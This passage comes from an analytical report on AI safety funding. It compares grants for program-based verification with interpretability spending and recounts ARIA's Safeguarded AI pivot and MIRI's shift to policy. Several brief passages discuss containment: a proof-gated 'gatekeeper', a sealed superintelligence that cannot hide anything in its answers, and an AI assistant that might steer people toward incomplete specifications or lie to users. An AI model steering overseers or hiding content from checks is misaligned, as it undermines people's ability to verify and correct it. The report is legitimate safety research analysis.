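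The UK's Alignment Project is a pooled fund of over £27 million (about $34 million), with contributions from foundations, AI companies and others. Its agenda covers a wide range of theory. For example, UK AISI's *Learning Theory* covers how training shapes what a model does in new situations, which is work on neural networks. Projects on formal specifications or verified programs would count as program-based work, but the fund's total doesn't show how many there are, so £27 million is only an upper limit on the fund's support for program-based work.

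LawZero, which Yoshua Bengio founded in June 2025, is developing Scientist AI, a non-agentic system meant to oversee other systems. Like program-based safety research, it hopes to base safety on an explicit model of the world. But its model relies on neural networks, so LawZero counts as program-based work only if the definition includes any separate component that predicts harm. The dataset records LawZero's founding but no funding amount.

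Small grants could matter for research on using programs as the AI, because one researcher can test an idea with little money. UK AISI's *Grants* describes awards of £50,000 to £200,000 for research on AI safety and security. *Manifund 2025 Regrants* describes individual experts who each have at least $100,000 to give away and often give early projects $5,000 to $50,000. Either funder could pay for an experiment on the readability of large synthesised programs or for an early version of Ruthenis's world model. Neither funder labels its grants by architecture.

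None of the funding above clearly pays for safety research on AI systems that are themselves programs. Companies such as Chollet's Ndea work on program-based AI, but they aim to make it more capable. Spending on research that describes neural networks as programs is also unknown, because the researchers who extract code from networks usually work in interpretability teams and share those teams' budgets.

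| Source of money | Amount | Period | Bet | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, three labelled grants | $1.54M | one from 2025, two undated | interpretability | high |
| Open Philanthropy to Timaeus | $1.56M | undated | interpretability and learning theory | high for the amount, medium for the bet |
| Schmidt Sciences | $0.3–1M per award | 2026 call | interpretability | high for award size, total unknown |
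| Goodfire's investors | $200M | two rounds to February 2026 | interpretability, partly commercial | high for the amount, low for its safety share |
| Developers' own teams | unpublished | continuing | mostly interpretability | very low |
| Coefficient Giving to Resolution | $160M, including $52M conditional | from July 2026 | neural networks, partly interpretability | high |
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | about $74M | programme of several years | programs as output | medium, since this is a budget |
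| NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20M | programme total | assurance, partly program-based | low for the bet |
| DARPA and NSF, AI Forge | about $1.5M per award | one year | both | low for the split |
| UK Alignment Project | about $34M | fund total | mostly theory, program-based share unknown | low for the bet |
| DARPA, neurosymbolic programme | not recorded | continuing | hybrids | total unknown |
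| LawZero | not recorded | from June 2025 | program-based only on a wide definition | low |

### How the definition changes the split

The sums below come from different periods and mix budgets with grants and investments, so they only show how much the result depends on which measure of interpretability is used. The narrower measure includes only the four grants worth $3.1 million, and the wider one adds Goodfire's $200 million.

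| What counts as program-based work | Total | Share against grants only | Share with Goodfire included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs as the AI | none identified | 0% | 0% |
| Programs as the AI or its output | $74M | 96% | 27% |
| The same, plus the NSF programme | $94M | 97% | 32% |
| The same, plus the entire Alignment Project | $128M | 98% | 39% |

The 96% comes almost entirely from comparing a national programme with four much smaller grants. Adding developers' teams to interpretability would lower every non-zero percentage in the last column.

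But including Goodfire's money biases the comparison in the other direction. It is commercial investment in a technique that safety researchers can use. So is much of what companies spend on automated proof and code verification, but the table includes none of that spending. A fair comparison would count commercial money for both approaches or for neither.

Only the first row is the same under all of these definitions. Research on programs as the AI, the main hedge against a change of architecture, has no identifiable funding. ARIA's money doesn't fill that gap, because it pays for checking a network's outputs, which is useful mainly while AI systems are still networks.

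### What funders give as their reasons

Funders' stated reasons don't suggest that they chose the present split as a hedge across AI architectures. Coefficient Giving says its thematic AI teams "hedge across different possible timelines", while a new team plans for transformative AI within the next few years, but it doesn't mention hedging across architectures. Short timelines make a change of architecture less likely, so the new team's focus probably shifts funding further towards neural networks.

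Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical safety research is a better test, because it offered $40 million across 21 areas and had room for unusual ideas. Most of the areas concern the behaviour or internals of neural networks. The closest to a bet on a different design is the area on more transparent architectures. But that work is meant to make models easier to understand, and a funder who was certain that neural networks will dominate could still support it. An earlier call for alignment proposals was even narrower, since its title limited it to projects that work with deep learning systems.

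The Leap Labs grant is an exception in its effects because it supported "model agnostic interpretability", which should work on many kinds of model and so has some value as a hedge. But Longterm Wiki quotes the funder as saying that it relied mainly on an outside technical adviser's recommendation, and the quoted explanation includes no argument about architectures.

Other funders diversify in different ways. Irving and colleagues describe Resolution as a portfolio of approaches that could all fail, and they think most safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches. Their argument is close to Krakovna's, but their portfolio covers methods and theories that assume neural networks will dominate. UK AISI asks applicants for research that wouldn't happen without its money, which helps neglected topics in general. Jaan Tallinn, one of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's two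 main donors, includes safety specifications for AI among his priorities, along with proposals such as off-switches and liability laws.

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation was advertising for someone to direct a programme on formal methods, which could become a large new source of program-based funding. Manifund reports that the foundation later removed the advertisement. It may have filled the job or dropped the idea. Even if the programme goes ahead, the need to verify what networks produce would be enough to justify it.

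In the July dataset, evaluations received about 93 times as much money as interpretability. Most of the value of evaluations would carry over to any system that responds to inputs, so this funding is the field's strongest existing protection against a change of architecture, though probably an accidental one. A funder who worries about such a change should count that money before concluding that the field has no hedge.

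### What the totals say about neglectedness

A rough annual estimate is more useful for new grants than the mixture of totals above. Interpretability spending might total roughly $100–250 million a year. Goodfire might spend $50–75 million a year if its latest round lasts two or three years. Developers' interpretability teams might cost another $50–150 million a year, and grants and academic awards might add $5–20 million.

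ARIA's budget provides about $15–18 million a year for program-based work if it lasts four or five years. Small grants and the relevant parts of other public programmes might add $5–20 million. The total is roughly $20–40 million a year, or about 7–29% of the combined funding for program-based safety and mechanistic interpretability. Safety research on AI systems that are themselves programs probably gets less than $5 million a year, or under 5% of the combined funding. These ranges are judgements, and the figure for developers' teams is their least reliable part.

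The worked allocation recommended 25% for program-based work. If the current share is 7%, an extra dollar there would be worth about 4.4 times as much as an extra dollar in interpretability. If the share is 29%, it would be worth slightly less than a dollar in interpretability. Research on programs as output may therefore be moderately neglected or already close to its proper share, and including commercial verification would make the second more likely. Research on programs as the AI is neglected in the sense that hardly anyone funds it.

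That doesn't prove that more money would achieve much. Interpretability papers multiplied while recorded grants stayed tiny. Researchers also had support from universities and companies, so judging the need for funding by the grant total would have greatly overestimated it. The same mistake is possible with verification, because companies have their own reasons to fund it.

A field may also be short of people rather than money. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its growth and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* argues that most of the tens of billions of dollars that philanthropists hope to spend on AI safety in the next several years is held up because very few advisers can find and check opportunities. It estimates that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would direct more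 than $30 million in the first year. The post is a job advertisement and may exaggerate the shortage, but its claim is consistent with the bulletin, which counts only about 75 staff for Coefficient Giving's billion dollars.

Program-based AI safety is a small, unfamiliar field, so few grantmakers can judge a proposal on program induction. If grantmakers are scarce, one who can may do more good by spending a week on a $70 million grant than on a $70,000 one. The field's low funding would then partly reflect the time needed to evaluate proposals, and a funder could help by hiring a specialist before offering any grants. Experienced researchers are also scarce. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that Resolution, which aims to have 40–80 staff within two years, may be competing with other new organisations for the same people.

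In an interview summarised by Tom Reed, Irving says alignment researchers inside AI companies face diminishing marginal returns. He proposes that they move to governments or independent non-profits, where they could continue to study neural networks. His view doesn't automatically favour program-based work, because a funder who agrees with him still has to compare verified programs with everything else those researchers might do outside the companies.

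Timaeus, an example of what an early grant can achieve, started in 2023 with $143,000 from a few individual grantmakers and three years later was part of an organisation with a $160 million grant. But its history is well known because it succeeded, and the same sum spread over unproven ideas would usually produce much less. The later grant is also evidence only that a funder was convinced, and doesn't show that the work made AI safer.

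The number of good proposals that go without funding is better evidence of marginal returns than the size of a field. A 2026 round by grantmaking.ai, a new funder of small AI safety projects, received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91, and the $1 million available paid for 33, according to Manifund. At least 58 endorsed projects therefore got nothing from that round, which suggests a lack of money held back small projects even while larger funders were short of staff.

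A funder could run the same test for program-based AI safety by offering perhaps $500,000 and paying specialists to review the applications. If the specialists endorsed 20 projects and the money covered five, more funding would probably be worthwhile. If they endorsed only one or two, the field would need people with better ideas before it needed a larger budget.

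## Institutions that changed their bets

ARIA's £59 million for Safeguarded AI is the largest identifiable sum behind program-based safety work. In 2025, ARIA cancelled a competition worth almost a third of that budget because it expected general AI models to provide much of the same capability anyway. A year earlier, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had moved its main effort from research to policy and communication, for different reasons.

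### The gatekeeper plan

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system operate only after a proof that it was safe enough. Developers usually test a model on a limited set of prompts and release it if unsafe answers are rare. Dalrymple objected that such tests give very little confidence about prompts outside the set. He wanted a guarantee of this form:

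P(unsafe outcome | system, *C*) ≤ *p* for every *C* in *I*

Here *I* is the possibly infinite family of all plausible starting conditions, *C* is one of them, and *p* is the highest acceptable risk. In one of his examples, the AI may have at most a one in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

For a power grid, adapted versions of leading AI models would first help experts write a mathematical model of the grid and its safety limits. People would review every change. Other adapted models would train a neural network to run the grid and would search for a proof that it stays within the limits. No one would deploy the network until a small, verified program had checked the proof.

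The plan therefore used neural networks at almost every step. Like Guaranteed Safe AI in general, it was never a bet that advanced AI would itself consist of programs.

Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas: building the modelling languages and proof checker, doing the specialised machine learning, and trying the result in real industries. The plan also had to succeed politically. Dalrymple hoped to show that this route could make superhuman AI safe to release within 15 years, and meanwhile earn more than 5% of what unconstrained AI could. He argued that the leading developers and governments might then each find it in their own interest to follow it.

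### Why ARIA stopped the £18 million competition

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a June call for proposals, offered £18 million in machine-learning funding to a single UK non-profit with world-class cybersecurity and a board whose sole mission was to serve humanity. Applicants had to bring at least £3.6 million in conditional commitments from other funders. ARIA also asked them to predict their results over two years, allowing for general improvements in AI.

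Dalrymple came to think that those general improvements would produce most of the needed progress. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he recalls telling colleagues that he would more likely than not select nobody, because he expected many of the capabilities to "come online soon by default". ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop, and the chief executive agreed. Applications were about to close, so the decision probably came shortly before the 1 October 2025 deadline. ARIA published the explanation on 28 November.

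His evidence was that each of the last four or five leading models had exceeded his expectations, as had measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. This was a reasonable but indirect basis for a forecast, because METR's results were about software development, while the programme needed models of physical systems and proofs about them.

Later results support the forecast more strongly for proofs than for specifications. AI agents wrote most of the proof for the xv6 operating system without special training. In the *SWE-Proof* experiments, a leading model fixed more bugs when researchers gave it a correct specification but gained nothing from writing its own. The cancelled competition would have paid for work on both proofs and specifications.

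Even so, the decision looks right for most of the £18 million. The winner would have spent 2026 and 2027 adapting models that newer ones might have overtaken before the contract ended. A proof checker or a modelling language doesn't go out of date in the same way, because each new model can use it.

### From power grids to firewalls

Nora Ammann, who had worked on the programme since before it began, took over as director in 2026, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In the revised *Safeguarded AI* thesis of May 2026, Ammann explains that the £18 million went into the mathematical tools. ARIA now has a broader aim for these tools. It wants large numbers of AI agents to produce verified software, hardware designs and scientific models, with people setting the requirements.

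Existing proof software was designed for people who work on one file at a time. Ammann wants something closer to a database, in which saving a result and checking its proof are the same operation. Each agent would work on its own copy, and when two copies conflicted, the database would report which constraint they had broken. The programme is also developing ways for people to write and audit specifications, because mistakes will concentrate there once agents write the proofs.

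ARIA also dropped a planned funding round for applications such as energy grids and supply chains and chose cybersecurity instead, although projects already under way could finish. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the new call for proposals, offers £20 million for three to six teams to build verified components and one independent team to attack them. The work runs in eight-week cycles, with six weeks of building, one of attacks, and one for reviewing the results and choosing a harder target.

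Cybersecurity suits formal verification unusually well. A remote attacker can only send data to a program and hope it does something its designers didn't intend. If engineers can specify everything the program may do and prove that it does nothing else, the attacker has no unintended behaviour to exploit. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann compares this with using AI to find and patch bugs, which helps attackers and defenders about equally and requires defenders to install each patch before someone exploits the bug. A DARPA programme that ran from 2012 to 2017 produced verified flight software, including for a manned helicopter, that expert attackers could not break.

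The argument covers only part of the problem. ARIA excludes deception of staff, badly configured systems, tampering with suppliers and physical side channels. It estimates that purely technical attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cybercrime, so even perfectly verified software would leave the rest.

The deadline for the first round of applications was 1 July 2026, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* doesn't yet name the successful applicants. ARIA has also moved the programme from its "Mathematics for Safe AI" area to one called "Trust Everything, Everywhere".

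### The agreement that didn't come

Faster AI progress was one reason for the new thesis. The other was that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so Ammann turned to making society more resilient to dangerous AI. In explaining why the grid and supply-chain round was dropped, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* adds that events had disproved the hope that developers might keep high-risk AI from the public.

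The gatekeeper needed an agreement because it would be expensive to use. In a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, Dalrymple describes the strictest version, in which a superintelligence stays in a sealed computer and answers only questions that have one provably best answer, so it has no room to hide anything in its reply. He guesses that such questions cover tasks worth 5–12% of GDP. That is a large market, but a company confined to it would earn far less than a rival that ignored the rule.

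Dalrymple no longer thinks the main players would accept such a limit. He points to reports that China has a large national project to end its dependence on foreign chip-making machines. Even if the project fails, he argues, China's leaders have enough reason to expect it to succeed that a general slowdown isn't in their interest. He still thinks the US and China could reach a narrower agreement to let only vetted organisations use the most capable models.

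His original schedule was also too slow. In 2022 he estimated that the work would take five to ten years, which critics thought wildly optimistic. He now says it would already have to be ready to prevent dangerous superintelligence. So even if general models had improved no faster than he expected, he might have had to change plans for the political reason. This makes his case weaker evidence about neural networks than the first reason alone suggests.

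### How neural progress changed the value of each bet

As neural networks improve, they write more code, find more vulnerabilities in existing code and make proofs easier to produce, all of which makes tools for checking code more valuable. The same progress makes a specially trained prover less valuable, because people can use a general model instead. A funder who had treated Safeguarded AI as a single program-based bet would have missed that its code-checking tools were gaining value while its prover was losing it.

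Tools for checking AI output are therefore a poor hedge against a change of architecture. They are most useful when neural networks do well. If progress stalled, proofs would still take a lot of work and fewer people would need the tools. A funder who backs both these tools and mechanistic interpretability is making two bets on a future dominated by neural networks.

Funding both approaches can still reduce risk in that future because they fail for different reasons: proof checkers fail when the specification is poor, and interpretability tools fail when researchers misread the model. If ARIA's security projects succeed, checking tools will deserve a much higher usefulness score in the neural outcome than the 0.1 in the worked allocation.

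ARIA's experience is weaker evidence about AI systems that are themselves programs, which the cancelled competition would not have funded. But the difficulty that ended the competition would be worse for these systems. A new kind of AI has to stay useful through years of development while general models improve, and its developers can't replace its core with the latest general model.

### What ARIA gave up

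Suppose a model writes a firewall and proves that the firewall passes only authorised traffic. The proof is valid whether or not the model is honest, and the firewall may stop other AI systems from breaking in. But the model can still lie to its users, explain how to make a weapon, or persuade an employee to hand over a password.

The gatekeeper was meant to provide a stronger kind of safety by predicting the consequences of an AI's actions, at least in a narrow setting such as a power grid. ARIA has given up an early test of that idea in a working industry. Nobody had shown that the gatekeeper would work, so no existing protection was lost. The original plan would also have done little to establish whether a chatbot was honest.

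The tooling still uses parts of the idea, including neural certificates. A neural certificate is a function, learned by a network, whose existence proves that a system behaves well. In the classic example, the function acts like the energy of a pendulum with friction. It falls at every step and is lowest when the system is at rest, so the system must settle down. Finding such a function for a power grid is hard, but checking one is much easier. Ammann wants the new database to store these certificates and still hopes to extend the work to grids and medical devices later.

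ARIA also gave up the secure non-profit that would have hosted the machine learning. The programme now depends on models that other organisations build and control. Ammann lists as open questions how much those models can help if they are not well aligned, and whether they will remain steerable through 2030. A proof checker catches a false proof, but it can't detect whether an AI assistant has steered people towards an incomplete specification.

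Dalrymple is relaxed about this dependence because he is now much more optimistic about neural networks. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. He now expects many well-aligned AIs, which could use the tools to prove things to one another and cooperate against dangerous ones. Verification in that plan works best if neural alignment has mostly succeeded, so it no longer protects against neural alignment failing, and the two bets have become more strongly correlated.

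Other researchers think it is too early to rely on that. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't yet truly superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expects many methods to stop working once models are superhuman.

### MIRI and the shortage of time

MIRI's main research from 2013 was agent foundations, the mathematics of how an ideal agent would reason and make decisions. This theory doesn't assume that the agent is a neural network, so it should have held up well if AI architectures changed. MIRI nevertheless made policy and communication its top priority in 2024. abramdemski (2024), a researcher on the agent foundations team, reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had eliminated the team as part of the change.

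MIRI said it made this change because it had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the development of leading AI systems for a very long time. Neither reason implies that the mathematics was wrong or applied to the wrong kind of AI. MIRI also continued to support some technical research.

Progress in neural networks probably mattered indirectly, by leaving less time for research. That would hurt any slow research programme, including an ambitious attempt to reverse-engineer a large model. A funder can't remove this shared cause of failure by diversifying across architectures.

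MIRI had also changed direction before. It dates its early focus on building a community to about 2006–2012 and an engineering-heavy research programme to 2017–2020. Because MIRI revises its plans this often, its choices are weaker evidence about any one plan.

ARIA lost hope that countries would agree to adopt a particular way of using AI, while MIRI gained some hope that they would agree to stop building it. These are different agreements, and the judgements are about two years apart, so both could be right. Dalrymple says coordination would be easy if everyone believed that the risk of catastrophe was 50% or more. MIRI's communication work is roughly an attempt to change what people believe about that risk.

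Architecture-neutral theory still has some funding. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects, including one by Vanessa Kosoy on the mathematics of learning agents, which is close in spirit to the work MIRI stopped.

### Should program-based work wait for better AI?

ARIA stopped funding machine learning that it expected to get for free, and the same reasoning could apply to much more of the field. If AI will soon do safety research cheaply, a funder might get far more research by saving its money until then.

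A hypothetical project shows when waiting makes sense. If it starts now, it costs £1 million and takes three years. In two years' time, AI agents will be able to do it in one year for £200,000. Waiting therefore saves £800,000, and the project still finishes on the same date.

Suppose one part of the project takes two years however good the AI is, for example because grid operators have to agree on what counts as a dangerous state. The delayed project then finishes a year later than the other, and waiting is a mistake if that year is worth more than £800,000. A better plan than either is to start the slow part now and leave the proofs until agents can write them.

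Proofs are a good candidate for postponing because a machine can check them. An agent learns immediately whether an attempt worked and can try again without a person, and developers can train new models on the results. ARIA expects this feedback to be harder to cheat than ordinary software tests, because a proof has to cover every case. The effort needed for large proofs seems to be falling quickly. Verifying the seL4 kernel took about 27 person-years, according to ARIA, while the xv6 project took 102 days with AI agents. The two projects proved different things, so the comparison shows only that the drop is large.

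But an automatic checker doesn't make a task easy. In *VeriContest*, the best model succeeded far less often at proofs than at code or specifications. The more dependable advantage is that people can accept a machine-checked proof without trusting the AI that wrote it.

Interpretability has no equivalent of a proof checker. An automated researcher could produce a convincing but incomplete account of a circuit, as human teams did with the small algebra networks, and someone would have to notice what was missing. The argument for waiting is therefore stronger for proof-writing, and a funder who accepts it should spend relatively more on interpretability now and save some of the verification money for later.

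Some people go much further than postponing the work. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of Redwood Research, told Transformer that he had left his safety job because he expected present strategies to be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. His view depends on the optimism that Leike and Greenblatt question. If they are right, the AI systems capable enough to take over the research may also be the first to produce work that people can't check and have good reason to doubt.

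The main argument against waiting is that much program-based work takes years to build. Safeguarded AI has been running since mid-2024. In 2026 Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that the theory, which would fill hundreds of pages, was on schedule and that useful tools should exist by the end of 2027. There was nothing to try out yet. A funder who waits until 2028 to start something similar might get through the mathematics faster, but would still have to build the software, find users and fix what those users disliked.

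Specifications, by contrast, are slow to write because the knowledge they need is scattered. ARIA reports that one team in the programme interviewed more than 80 people in drug supply chains before it could decide which uses of AI to pursue. Even in computing, the only description of how a processor should behave is typically a prose document of hundreds of pages, and engineers discover its ambiguities when two versions of the processor behave differently. Dalrymple thinks auditing a full scientific world model might take thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists, with help from AI.

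Trained people are the other constraint. Each of ARIA's security teams needs to understand formal proof, the use of AI agents and a particular kind of software. ARIA set up a matching service for applicants who lack one of these skills, which suggests it didn't expect existing teams to have all three.

This reply doesn't hold for every part of program-based work. By ARIA's own reasoning, the 22 theory projects look vulnerable, because AI is learning to prove theorems well. Stopping them in late 2025 would have saved little, since much of the work was already under way, but a new funder should hesitate before paying for a similar set. There is a better case for funding interviews with operators, attempts to break specifications, and training now. A funder can also commit to a team but not to its targets, as ARIA does with its eight-week cycles, to avoid paying for a proof that the next model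 could write.
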